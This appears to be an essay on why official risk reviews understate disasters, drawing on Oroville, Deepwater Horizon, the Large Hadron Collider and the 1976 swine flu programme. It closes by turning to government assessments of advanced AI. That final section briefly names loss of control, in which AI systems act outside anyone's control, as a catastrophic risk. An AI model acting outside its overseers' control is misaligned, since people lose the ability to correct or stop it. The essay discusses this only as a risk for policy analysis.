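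At Oroville, the state rebuilt the main chute and added a concrete apron and a buried wall below the lip of the emergency spillway. In FERC's *Submittal of Lake Oroville Probable Maximum Flood Update, Spillway Recovery Project* (2018), a letter to the state, the regulator warned that the worst plausible flood could still send about 420,000 cubic feet per second over the lip, at least 100,000 more than the new design allowed for. The regulator wanted the state to call the structure an auxiliary spillway because it would carry more water than the main spillway in such a flood. The state objected. In July 2022 the regulator repeated its view but let the old name stand, according to Friends of the River (2022). In the 2018 letter, the regulator also asked the state to evaluate changes that would keep waves from washing over the main dam in such a flood, and to check whether the emergency spillway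 could safely carry the water. The state replied by proposing further studies of how easily the hillside erodes, according to Friends of the River's *FOR Oroville PMF and Spillway Design Flood Memo* (2022).

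## What reviewers and their agencies gain by playing a risk down

TEPCO's managers could postpone a seawall without the added risk appearing in the company's accounts. Government reviewers have a similar incentive to play risks down. Critics blame them for the cost of the precautions if they warn of a disaster that never comes, while most of the harm falls on other people if they stay quiet and the disaster happens. A reviewer who estimates a probability honestly and correctly can therefore still be better off not warning.

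### When it pays to warn

Suppose a disaster has probability p and a warning would prevent the harm. A false alarm costs F, and a missed disaster costs M. On average a warning costs (1 − p) × F and silence costs p × M, so warning is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

The answer depends on whose costs go into the formula. The figures below are invented:

| | Society | The official |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm (F) | 1 | 1 |
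| Cost of a missed disaster (M) | 1,000 | 4 |
| Warn if the probability is above | 0.1% | 20% |
| Average cost of warning about a 5% danger | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average cost of silence about a 5% danger | 50 | 0.2 |

Staying silent about a 5% danger does society about fifty times as much expected harm as warning of it, but does the official only a fifth as much. For any danger between 0.1% and 20%, the official does better by dismissing it, even though society would do better with a warning. That range includes every risk with a likelihood score of 2 or 3 on the British risk register.

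Nobody has measured how much officials personally lose by missing a disaster or by warning of one, but the earlier cases suggest that reviewers often suffer little for a miss compared with the damage. The engineers who investigated Oroville declined to blame any one person, and Japanese courts acquitted three TEPCO executives. Warning can hurt an official right away, as the IMF economists who feared for their careers believed. The ratio of 4 to 1 may be too low for someone as exposed as the TEPCO executives, who spent years in court. It is more plausible for one of several people who drafted a committee's report.

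Short terms of office widen the gap. If a disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens during the 40-year life of a precaution is 33%. An official who warns only when the chance is at least 20% would therefore warn if held responsible for all 40 years. Over a four-year term the chance is only 4%, so the same official would say nothing. Ten officials in a row could stay silent, each with a 96% chance of leaving office before anything went wrong.

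### What American voters reward

Politicians decide whether to pay for precautions, and they answer to voters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward governments for protecting them against natural disasters. They matched federal spending and disaster damage in each county with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning. They compared each county with itself over time, so that places that always flood or always vote the same way would not distort the result, and adjusted for national swings.

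When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

To find out what preparedness was worth, Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles. They estimated that 1% more spending, or $6.7 million, reduced damage by 0.105%, which is $49.4 million in a typical four-year cycle. That is $7.37 for each dollar spent. Flood defences go on working after that, so they added the benefits in later cycles, assuming that the works lose 6% of their value each year and discounting future money by 4% a year:

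7.37 / (1.04^4 × 1.06^4 − 1) ≈ $15

The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range of about $3 to $28 per dollar, before allowing for any error in the assumptions. It is also an average for projects the government chose to fund, and the next project on the list might return less. But even $3 per dollar would be a good return.

Healy and Malhotra found little support for the idea that short terms of office explain the lack of votes. A flood wall may prove useful only after the president who paid for it has left, but voters did not reward even projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Voters responded only to relief paid directly to individuals. Relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did.

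Later research suggests that voters do want prevention. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed Americans and found that a large majority wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes or less money for other programmes. Respondents rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. Real ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suspect that voters seldom hear about prevention, while relief follows an event that is already in the news. They also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief.

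Both findings can be true, because a survey tells people about a prevention policy and an election campaign may not. Politicians who expect no credit for prevention have the same reason to neglect it whether voters are indifferent or uninformed. If voters are uninformed, publicity could change that incentive. Neither study looked at the officials who write risk assessments, so this evidence does more to explain why governments don't act on reviews than why the reviews themselves contain mistakes.

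### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded over BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. Oil flowed until mid-July. About 4.9 million barrels left the well, and 4.1 million of them went into the sea, according to *The 2010 Oil Spill*, a report for Congress (Alexander 2011).

The regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department. Its staff had reviewed the environmental risks four times. They published two full environmental impact statements in April 2007, one for a nationwide drilling programme and one for a set of lease sales in the Gulf. They published a shorter assessment that October, and in April 2009 they used a checklist to approve BP's plan for the well.

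In the 2007 statements, officials used past spills in American waters to estimate that a large spill would release about 1,500 barrels from a platform or 4,600 from a pipeline. They modelled how a slick of 4,600 barrels would spread and break up, but nothing larger. They concluded that oil from deep water would do little harm because it would degrade before it reached the shore. At its peak the Macondo well released 62,000 barrels a day, or 4,600 barrels in less than two hours.

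After the blowout, the White House Council on Environmental Quality examined these reviews. Its *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010) notes that MMS officials had called spills of more than 1,000 barrels "low-probability events". Three pages later in the same statement, they put the chance of at least one such spill over 40 years at 69% to 86%. Alexander found another passage that put the chance of a spill of more than 10,000 barrels above 99%. That figure probably covers a larger area or programme, because spills above 10,000 barrels can't be more likely than spills above 1,000. Officials did not analyse the effects of a spill that size.

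MMS officials knew of a much bigger spill in the same gulf. In 1979 a Mexican well, Ixtoc I, blew out and leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months. The officials discussed the harm it did to wildlife but left it out of their probability estimates because it happened outside American waters. Mexican equipment or rules may have been worse, which would justify giving the accident less weight, but not ignoring it.

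Companies had drilled about 3,750 deepwater wells in the Gulf by 2010. Even if none before Macondo had caused a catastrophic spill, by the 3/n rule that record could rule out only a risk above about 1 in 1,250 per well. At that risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in another 1,000 wells would be 55%.

MMS is easier to defend on legal grounds than on statistical ones. American law did not require officials to study the worst case, and courts had accepted general reviews early in the leasing process. In an Alaskan case, judges refused to make officials consider a 100,000-barrel spill before selling leases, partly because officials could study larger spills once a company had a definite plan to drill.

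But nobody did that later study in the Gulf. The Minerals Management Service's *Proposed Gulf of Mexico OCS Oil and Gas Lease Sale 206* (2007) reports that in October staff found no new information that would change the April conclusions. When BP submitted its plan, staff had 30 days to decide and used a categorical exclusion, which exempts an activity from full review because similar activities have done no significant harm. The exclusion dated from the 1980s, before deepwater drilling was common. So reviewers in 2007 could leave the largest spills to a later stage, and their colleagues in 2009 relied on the 2007 analysis.

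MMS had an earlier chance to correct this. In a study published in 2000, MMS staff warned that stopping a deepwater blowout could take up to 120 days and asked for more research on what would happen to the oil. Officials decided that such a release was very unlikely and that no decision needed to wait for the research. Scientists later published several studies on the subject, but the 2007 reviewers did not incorporate them.

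### Revenue, industry data and alarm

MMS also sold the drilling leases and collected royalties on the oil. James Watt, Ronald Reagan's interior secretary, had set it up in 1982 to expand offshore drilling, according to Grossman (2011). The national commission that President Obama appointed to investigate the spill concluded that the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Bob Graham, the commission's co-chairman, said three former MMS directors had described how this conflict led to "revenue trumping safety", according to E&E News' *Spill panel releases offshore drilling recommendations* (2011). (Graham also called the agency the government's second-largest source of revenue after income tax, which is an exaggeration, since payroll taxes raise far more.)

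The directors were describing their own agency, so their evidence about its priorities is strong, but it does not show that anyone chose 4,600 barrels to protect revenue. The Council on Environmental Quality did not judge whether the individual reviews were adequate. People with nothing to gain from the result also commonly make the mistake of averaging a convenient record.

The Atomic Energy Commission, Britain's agriculture ministry and Japan's nuclear regulator had the same conflict of interest, since each had an industry to protect. Britain's Department of Health had no such conflict, but it still expected a coronavirus outbreak to cause only 200 deaths. A conflict of interest makes a dismissal more suspect, but agencies also dismiss risks without one.

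MMS also depended on BP for information about the well. In its exploration plan, BP estimated a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day, more than twice the actual peak flow. BP said it was equipped to handle 300,000 barrels a day. MMS field staff checked the estimate against this claimed capacity, which was also BP's number. Neither number appeared in the agency's environmental reviews.

Dependence on industry is usually a problem because companies have reason to understate danger. In this case, BP's estimate of the danger was far higher than the regulator's, but its figure for the response was doubtful. In almost three months, responders captured only about 800,000 barrels before the oil reached the sea. Regulators would have needed their own experts to question BP's claim, but Graham said they lacked that expertise and were "consistently outmatched", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks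 Industry, Federal Actions*.

Fear of causing alarm may have affected officials after the blowout too. Winerman reported for PBS that, according to the commission, the White House had stopped government scientists from publishing worst-case estimates of the leak in late April or early May 2010. Officials replied that in early May the interior secretary and the Coast Guard admiral in charge had publicly said the leak could exceed 100,000 barrels a day. In a working paper quoted in Earthjustice's *Commission Excoriates Government's Oil Spill Response*, commission staff argued that discussing such figures in public might have made the response more urgent. Southwood's fear that parents would refuse vaccines was easier to defend, because a vaccine scare could have killed children, while alarm about oil that was already leaking would have done much less harm.

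In May 2010 the interior secretary ordered MMS split into two bureaus, one for leasing and one for safety, and moved revenue collection to a separate office, according to the Department of the Interior's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*. The commission's co-chairmen thought this did not go far enough because the new units still answered to the same senior official. From June 2010 drilling companies had to submit blowout scenarios and worst-case estimates with their plans.

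The leasing bureau, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, now studies what a very large blowout would do. In 2021 it published the second revision of its *Gulf of Mexico Catastrophic Spill Event Analysis*, which it said cost $66,000 to produce. The original presumably cost more, but such an analysis costs so little compared with the agency's revenue that money is a poor explanation for not having one in 2007.

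### How organisations miss warnings without meaning to

Sociologists who have studied disasters think people often fail to recognise the danger at all, whereas the threshold model assumes that reviewers see it and weigh up what to say.

Barry Turner based *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) on 84 official British accident reports from 1965 to 1975. Turner argued that disasters have an "incubation period", often of years, in which warning signs accumulate but nobody puts them together. People explain the signs away using accepted beliefs, or each have only part of the information, or dismiss complaints because they come from outsiders. At Aberfan in Wales, where a coal tip slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people, local people had complained about the tip for years. Turner worked only from accident reports, whose writers already knew which signs had mattered. Organisations that avoided disaster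 may have ignored just as many signs.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) studies one case much more closely, using NASA's internal documents, the presidential commission's interviews and Vaughan's own interviews. She found that NASA staff had mostly followed their procedures, though she had expected to find that managers had broken safety rules to keep to the launch schedule. Each time hot gas damaged a rubber ring and the shuttle returned safely, engineers analysed the damage, accepted it and used it as the standard for the next flight. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". The investigators of the 2003 Columbia accident found that NASA had come to accept damage from falling foam in much the same way.

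Vaughan's account limits what the threshold model can explain, because managers who believe a flight is safe are not weighing their own interests against the crew's. Incentives still matter in her account, because pressure to launch on time had shaped what engineers regarded as normal long before the night of the decision. Her evidence is detailed, but it comes from one organisation.

Pressure for agreement can silence people who notice a problem. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked volunteers to match the lengths of lines after several of his assistants, posing as other volunteers, had all given the same wrong answer. The volunteers repeated the wrong answer about a third of the time, but much less often when one assistant answered correctly. Judging risks is harder than comparing lines, and reviewers may have careers at stake, so the pressure on them could be greater. These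 results are a reason to publish dissent, as the IMF's evaluators recommended after finding groupthink among the fund's staff.

Lee Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) examines plans for evacuating the area around a nuclear power station on Long Island, cleaning up very large oil spills and protecting civilians in a nuclear war. Clarke called them "fantasy documents" because nobody had good evidence that they would work and because they served mainly to persuade the public that experts had the danger under control. He relied on the plans and the disputes around them, which are good evidence that a plan was unrealistic but weaker evidence of why its writers produced it.

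BP's response plan listed walruses among the local wildlife, though none live in the Gulf of Mexico. Representative Ed Markey pointed this out at a congressional hearing in June 2010. A plan like this can make a review worse, because reviewers who believe that a company can clean up 300,000 barrels a day have less reason to study what a large spill would do.

### When officials gain by exaggerating

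Incentives can also favor playing a risk up. An agency whose budget depends on a threat gains when the threat looks serious, and researchers who warn of a catastrophe get attention and grants. The most common form may be defensive caution, where a reviewer who fears blame can recommend an expensive precaution because somebody else will pay for it. In the model, this official loses 1 from a false alarm and 10,000 from a miss, and therefore warns at a probability of 0.01%, a tenth of society's threshold.

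Drug regulators are a plausible example. Newspapers can name the patients whom a dangerous medicine harmed, but nobody can identify those who died waiting for a good one. Governments have also acted on dangers that never arrived, as the United States did in 1976 when it vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic.

Oil regulators faced this complaint when the government suspended deepwater drilling after Deepwater Horizon. Staff of the House Oversight Committee (2012) later collected accounts of the harm to businesses and local governments around the Gulf. One owner with 35 years in the oil trade refused to risk doing business in the United States again. These accounts come from people who had lost money, and they don't show whether the suspension cost more than the accidents it might have prevented. But false alarms and long delays do harm people, and F is not always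 small.

Whether officials understate or overstate a risk probably depends on which mistake people can see. If a catastrophe has not happened in living memory, people can see what precautions cost but the victims are hypothetical, so officials gain by playing the danger down. After a disaster, the victims are real, and officials have more to fear from missing a second one than from raising a false alarm. MMS and its successors, for example, moved from a checklist approval to a drilling ban in just over a year.

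Incentives don't explain some cases. Britain's 2019 estimate of deaths from influenza was about 4,000 times its estimate for a new coronavirus. A general wish to reassure the public, or to win a larger budget, would have pushed both estimates in the same direction. Officials could have underestimated deaths from a coronavirus without gaining anything from it.

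## How often reviewers who dismiss a risk turn out to be right

The earlier cases can show how dismissals go wrong but not how often, because people re-examined those reviews only after a disaster or a near miss. Hallett's inquiry identified more than 18,000 relevant documents on British pandemic planning. Governments don't make that effort when officials call a danger remote and it never happens.

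Most dismissals turn out to be right because the dangers in question are rare. If a danger has a 1% chance of happening within five years, a reviewer who dismisses it will look right 99 times in 100, even without reading anything. A reviewer who says 1% when the true figure is 5% will still look right 95 times in 100. A high success rate is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer was careful. One failure is also poor evidence of carelessness, although people who know about the failure find that hard to accept.

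### How knowing the outcome changes people's judgement

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff reported the founding experiments on hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975). He gave students in Israel a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group read only that. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred. The sentence named a different outcome for each group, so three of them received a false ending. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

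In Fischhoff's study, students who didn't know the ending gave the British a 34% chance of victory, while those told that the British had won gave them 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in all of them the reported outcome seemed more likely to people who believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. The effect was strongest for outcomes that had seemed least likely beforehand, so it is a particular problem when judging a review that called a disaster remote.

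Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account included the statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students told of a British victory rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, and those told of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.1. Inquiry members who read thousands of old documents after a disaster are in the same position, because the memo that proved correct now looks like one that everybody should have noticed. In further experiments, Fischhoff found that people were largely unaware of the effect. They overestimated both what they would have known without being told the outcome and what others had known.

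Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. One, with 890 participants, found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but the other two, from 2024 and 2025, did not find the effect. The figure of 10.8 points is therefore not a reliable measure of how far hindsight distorts an inquiry. Fischhoff also allowed that some of the change could be sensible, since people can learn something about the odds from an outcome.

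Outcome bias is a different mistake. It means judging a decision by its result, even when the result gives no evidence of what the decision-maker could have known. People can make this mistake even when they know the odds. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) described a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. Twenty students rated the doctor's decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor had known the same things in both versions.

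The sample was tiny, but this result has held up well. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. The gap between ratings of the successful and failed decisions was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original. It appeared even among people who said that outcomes should not count.

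Baron and Hershey accepted that a bad result is a fair reason to suspect a bad decision when an outsider doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. The public is usually in that position when a disaster follows an official review. But once an inquiry has published the scenarios, numbers and internal doubts, the outcome adds little to what those documents show about the decision.

### What a perfectly scored register would produce

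Suppose a government lists 80 independent dangers and gives each a 1% chance of happening within five years, and suppose every one of those scores is correct. The chance that at least one of the disasters happens is

1 − 0.99^80 ≈ 55%

So a register without a single mistake would more often than not contain a disaster that officials had rated very unlikely. The table compares it with registers that understate every risk:

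| Disasters in five years | Every risk really is 1% | Every risk is really 3% | Every risk is really 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 9% | 2% |
| One | 36% | 22% | 7% |
| Two | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Three or more | 5% | 43% | 77% |

Exactly one disaster is more likely if the register's 1% risks are right than if the true risks are 3%. Three or more disasters would be about nine times as likely if the risks are 3%. But real dangers are not independent. A storm can cause floods and power cuts in the same week, so several listed disasters will sometimes happen together even if the register is sound.

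An entry's score is more likely to have been badly wrong if the disaster it describes happens. If 1,000 entries are scored at 1% and 50 of them should have been scored at 20%, then over five years the 950 correct entries would produce about 9.5 disasters and the 50 bad ones about 10. A disaster would then raise the chance that its entry's score was badly wrong from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 2. That justifies an inquiry, but about half of these inquiries would examine officials who had scored the risk correctly. If only 10 of the 1,000 entries were bad, the chance after a disaster would be about 1 in 6.

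Vague wording makes a verdict even harder to fault. On the British probability yardstick, a 4% chance is also "remote". If officials correctly used that word for 80 independent dangers, each with a 4% chance of causing a disaster within five years, there would be a 96% chance of at least one disaster in that time, and about three would be expected.

### The Large Hadron Collider

One well-known dismissal seems to have been right. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built the Large Hadron Collider to smash protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Some people feared that the collisions could make microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more of the same. CERN's management asked five physicists to review the danger, and their *Review of the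 Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) found "no basis for any concerns".

The collider has since run for about a dozen years without harm. By the method used for the Texas winters, that record alone rules out only a yearly risk above about 22%. The case for its safety has to rest on the argument the physicists made before they switched it on.

They started with cosmic rays, particles from space, some of which have far more energy than the collider can produce. More than 3 × 10^22 rays with at least the collider's energy have hit the Earth since it formed. Each of the collider's two main detectors was expecting about 10^17 collisions in its lifetime, so the Earth has already been through the equivalent of roughly 100,000 such programmes. By the 3/n rule, that limits the chance of disaster to about 3 in 100,000 for the whole programme. This is not low enough, because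 with 6.5 billion people then alive it would allow about 200,000 expected deaths. The Sun, with 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, has been through the equivalent of a billion programmes, which lowers the limit to 3 in a billion and the expected deaths to about 20.

Ellis and colleagues recognised a weakness in this comparison. A cosmic ray that hit the Earth would throw any new particle forward at great speed, perhaps out the other side, while a particle made in the collider might move slowly enough to stay. They answered that an electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth or the Sun anyway. A neutral one might escape from both, but not from a white dwarf or a neutron star, which are extremely dense dead stars. If cosmic rays made dangerous black holes, the black holes would have destroyed these stars long before they reached the ages astronomers observe.

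This reasoning differs from extrapolating from an uneventful past. ERCOT estimated plant breakdowns from three winters with no storm like the one it needed to plan for. The physicists used a record of an enormous number of collisions at least as violent as the ones they planned, then looked for ways the record might be misleading.

They also did not depend on a single theory. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate at once by a process called Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed it. The analysis of black holes that Ellis and colleagues relied on allowed for the possibility that they do not evaporate, and used the survival of white dwarfs to rule out danger. CERN's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* praised this analysis for making a worst-case assumption wherever theory or data were uncertain. Ord and colleagues, the Oxford researchers behind the argument-error formula, described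 the result as three arguments in sequence, each covering part of the gap left by the one before. A mistake about Hawking radiation would not undo the whole safety case, because the evidence from white dwarfs does not depend on it.

Four of the five reviewers worked in CERN's theory division, so they had much the same conflict of interest as the regulators who promoted the industries they supervised. The laboratory's Scientific Policy Committee, a body of 20 outside scientists, checked the work. According to CERN, five of them studied it in detail and the whole committee agreed with the findings. The check was not wholly independent, since the committee advises CERN's council. But the masses and ages of white dwarfs are published, so critics can test the white dwarf argument without trusting CERN. The panel also said the argument would need more work before it could cover much more powerful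 colliders.

Some critics still thought the reviewers were too confident. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) points out that physicists never published a probability for a black-hole disaster, although Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five reviewers, cited one below 1 in 10^40 at an Oxford conference. Nobody can justify a number that small after allowing for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong.

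Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists calculated that its chance of making a dangerous strangelet was below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that calculation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

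The Brookhaven collider had been running safely for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that it was safe. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* points out that people can only live on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence about how often planets are destroyed. Stars are better evidence, because astronomers could have watched other stars explode and lived to report it. Tegmark and Bostrom calculated a new limit on the risk of 1 in a trillion a year, partly from the date when the Earth formed. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* disputes that step, arguing that if catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, the date can't be used to estimate the rate.

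Ord and colleagues wanted another stage of analysis of the Large Hadron Collider's safety after the 2008 review. As an illustration, they set a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and assumed a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed. The chance of disaster if it was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no basis for assuming it was that low. Their request was reasonable given the stakes, but 0.15% is easier to defend than they suggested because the safety argument has several layers. If only the white dwarf calculation were wrong, a disaster would still require extra dimensions of space, the failure of Hawking radiation and an unexplained way for black holes to lose their charge.

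### Swine flu in 1976 and 2009

Officials can also be wrong when they take a risk seriously. In February 1976, laboratories identified a new influenza virus among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the 1918 virus and had spread to more than 200 recruits, one of whom had died. When the government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March, they noted that people under 50 had no antibodies to it and that, unusually, manufacturers had time to make a vaccine before the next flu season. Most of the advisers privately thought the chance of a pandemic was between 2% and 20%, but they did not compare their figures at the meeting. They recommended vaccinating the population.

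*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) gives an insider's account of what followed. David Sencer directed the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) at the time. The programme had a budget of $137 million and vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. By December the virus had still not spread, and doctors were reporting more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials stopped the programme on 16 December, the pandemic never came, and Sencer lost his job.

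The decision to prepare looks better when judged without the knowledge that no pandemic came. Influenza killed an estimated 546,000 Americans in the 1918 pandemic, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. Suppose a new pandemic would have killed only 50,000, and the vaccine would have saved half of them. At a 2% chance of a pandemic, the programme would have saved 500 lives on average, at about $274,000 each. At a 20% chance, it would have saved 5,000, at about $27,000 each. Officials made the same point in their proposal, writing that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

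The officials' reasoning about frequency was weaker. In February 1976, the virologist Edwin Kilbourne had written that pandemics came every 11 years. But the three pandemics of the twentieth century came in 1918, 1957 and 1968, and gaps of 39 and 11 years are no evidence of a cycle. The next pandemic that the World Health Organization declared came in 2009, 41 years later. Officials also knew of two people who had caught swine flu from pigs, in 1974 and 1975, without starting an outbreak. New strains that caused no outbreak were much less likely to be recorded than those that became pandemics.

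Their other mistake was to treat making the vaccine and giving it as one decision. One adviser wanted to stockpile it, while colleagues feared, with good reason, that flu would spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people. But they never agreed what evidence would make them pause, and by the time vaccination began in the autumn the virus had been absent for months. Sencer and Millar concede that the decision to start vaccinating deserves "serious question and debate", although they still think it better to overreact when lives are at stake. Their concession carries more weight because they were defending their own programme.

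In 2009 a different swine flu virus did cause a pandemic, but it was much milder than planners had feared. Britain had a few hundred deaths, compared with a worst case in the tens of thousands. Hine's review found the British response proportionate. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused health authorities of wasting public money and of secrecy about their advisers' links with drug companies. The complaint about secrecy would have been just as fair if millions had died, but the complaint about waste depends heavily on the pandemic having turned out mild.

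### Why nobody has a hit rate

To find out how often reviewers are right, someone has to collect all their verdicts, including the unremarkable ones, and compare them with events. The British government has made a start. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) has a section on the past year's risks, which lists eight examples of incidents that needed a cross-government response. They include the January storms, two terrorist attacks, an outbreak of meningitis in Kent and record June temperatures of 37.3°C.

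Officials did not give the register's scores for these risks or say which other risks had not occurred, so the list can't be used to calculate a hit rate. That would also require a rule for how large an incident must be to match an entry. In May 2026 an outbreak of hantavirus on the ship MV Hondius led to the evacuation of more than 20 British nationals. The register has an entry for outbreaks of emerging disease, but its score applies to a reasonable worst case. An official could count the Hondius outbreak as a hit because it was an outbreak of the kind listed, or as a miss because the worst case did not occur.

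Even a complete tally would take a long time to become useful. If officials kept giving each of the same 80 dangers a 1% chance of happening within five years, then after 20 years they would have 320 estimates to check and should expect about three disasters. Seven or more would happen only about 1 time in 20 if the scores were right, but more than 4 times in 5 if the true risks were 3%. Twenty years of consistent scoring could therefore show that the scores were three times too low. After 2019, British officials changed the width of their likelihood bands and the period the bands cover, so they would have to rescore old entries before combining them with new ones.

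Economic forecasts come closer to a proper test, because forecasters publish a figure for the same countries every year, whether or not a recession follows. But the share of correct forecasts is misleading here too. If 100 yearly forecasts cover 12 recessions, a forecaster who always predicts growth is right 88% of the time but misses every recession. A useful score has to count separately how many recessions the forecaster predicted and how many of the predicted recessions happened. These two numbers were in dispute after 2008, when the IMF's critics complained of missed warnings and its staff worried about false alarms.

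### Faults a reader could have found beforehand

A review's outcome can be better or worse than its reasoning. The Brookhaven collider did no harm, although its safety argument contained a flaw. Southwood's working party on mad cow disease reasoned carefully about food from what scientists knew in 1989, but 178 people later died. Grading the two reviews by results would wrongly rank Brookhaven's above Southwood's.

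A better test of a review is whether a reader could have found its fault without knowing what happened next. In several of the earlier cases, a reader easily could have. Lewis and colleagues published their criticism of the reactor study six months before the Three Mile Island accident. American oil regulators called large spills improbable and, three pages later, calculated that one was likely. British health officials compared deaths from a contained coronavirus with deaths from uncontained influenza.

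An early warning is weaker evidence that officials underestimated a danger than an error in their review. People remember Rajan's speech about banks and Okamura's question about the Jogan tsunami because events bore them out, while warnings that came to nothing are mostly forgotten. Kilbourne was also an eminent expert who warned early, but the swine flu pandemic he feared in 1976 never came. Hindsight can also affect the search for errors, since the students in Fischhoff's experiment found different facts important depending on the ending they had read. One remedy would be to give assessors a mixture of old reviews with the outcomes removed and ask them to mark the errors. If they found just as many in the reviews that no disaster followed, the errors would still be real, but they would be a poor guide to which dangers officials had underestimated.

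Ord and colleagues suggest another check, which doesn't require a catastrophe. If the method behind an estimate also predicts smaller, more common accidents, reviewers can compare those predictions with the accident record. ERCOT could have done this before the 2021 storm, because breakdowns in the 2011 freeze had been about 50% higher than in its extreme case.

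## What official assessments of advanced AI say

Nobody knows yet whether the official reviews of advanced AI are right, so for now readers can judge them only by their contents. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors. Today's systems write text and computer code, answer expert questions and, as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Reviewers have considered several ways these systems could cause a catastrophe. A terrorist might use one to make a weapon, or a power grid that depends on one might fail. Another is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining it is hard or impossible.

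In February 2024 a House of Lords committee said that concerns about the worst dangers of advanced AI were exaggerated. By October 2026 British ministers were planning for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm.

### The House of Lords committee in February 2024

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee looked three years ahead in its report *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn patterns from huge amounts of text. The committee heard 41 expert witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence. Its specialist adviser was Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford.

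The peers used the National Risk Register's impact scale to describe how bad an outcome could be. The scale defines a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or tens of billions of pounds in damage. They treated existential risk, a global threat to human life, as a separate category. They did not attempt the full national assessment process and called their categories approximate.

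The committee wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario for each of four near-term dangers (cyber attacks, terrorism, child abuse images and disinformation), and expected impacts from minor to moderate. It also described three routes to catastrophe, but gave no worst-case scenario for any of them. In the first, a model helps someone make and release a chemical or biological agent. In the second, models become capable of far more destructive hacking. In the third, a model linked to water, gas or electricity systems fails suddenly, and engineers struggle to fix it because they can't see how it reaches its answers.

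The peers concluded that catastrophes of this kind were "not likely within three years", but that nobody could rule them out. They based this on what they called the majority of their evidence. Besides oral testimony, they cited five written submissions, from the Royal Academy of Engineering, the government's science department, and three companies that develop the models, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The committee had warned that some organisations might gain from emphasising the risks or from playing them down, so it isn't obvious which way the companies' evidence leaned.

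Other witnesses gave reasons to doubt that anyone could make such a forecast. Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said officials had well-understood warning indicators for pandemics but no agreed ones for AI catastrophes. John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems at York, said aviation engineers design software so that they can find a fault quickly. He thought nobody could yet analyse language models in that way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the nuclear industry has to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, and that AI developers could not do this.

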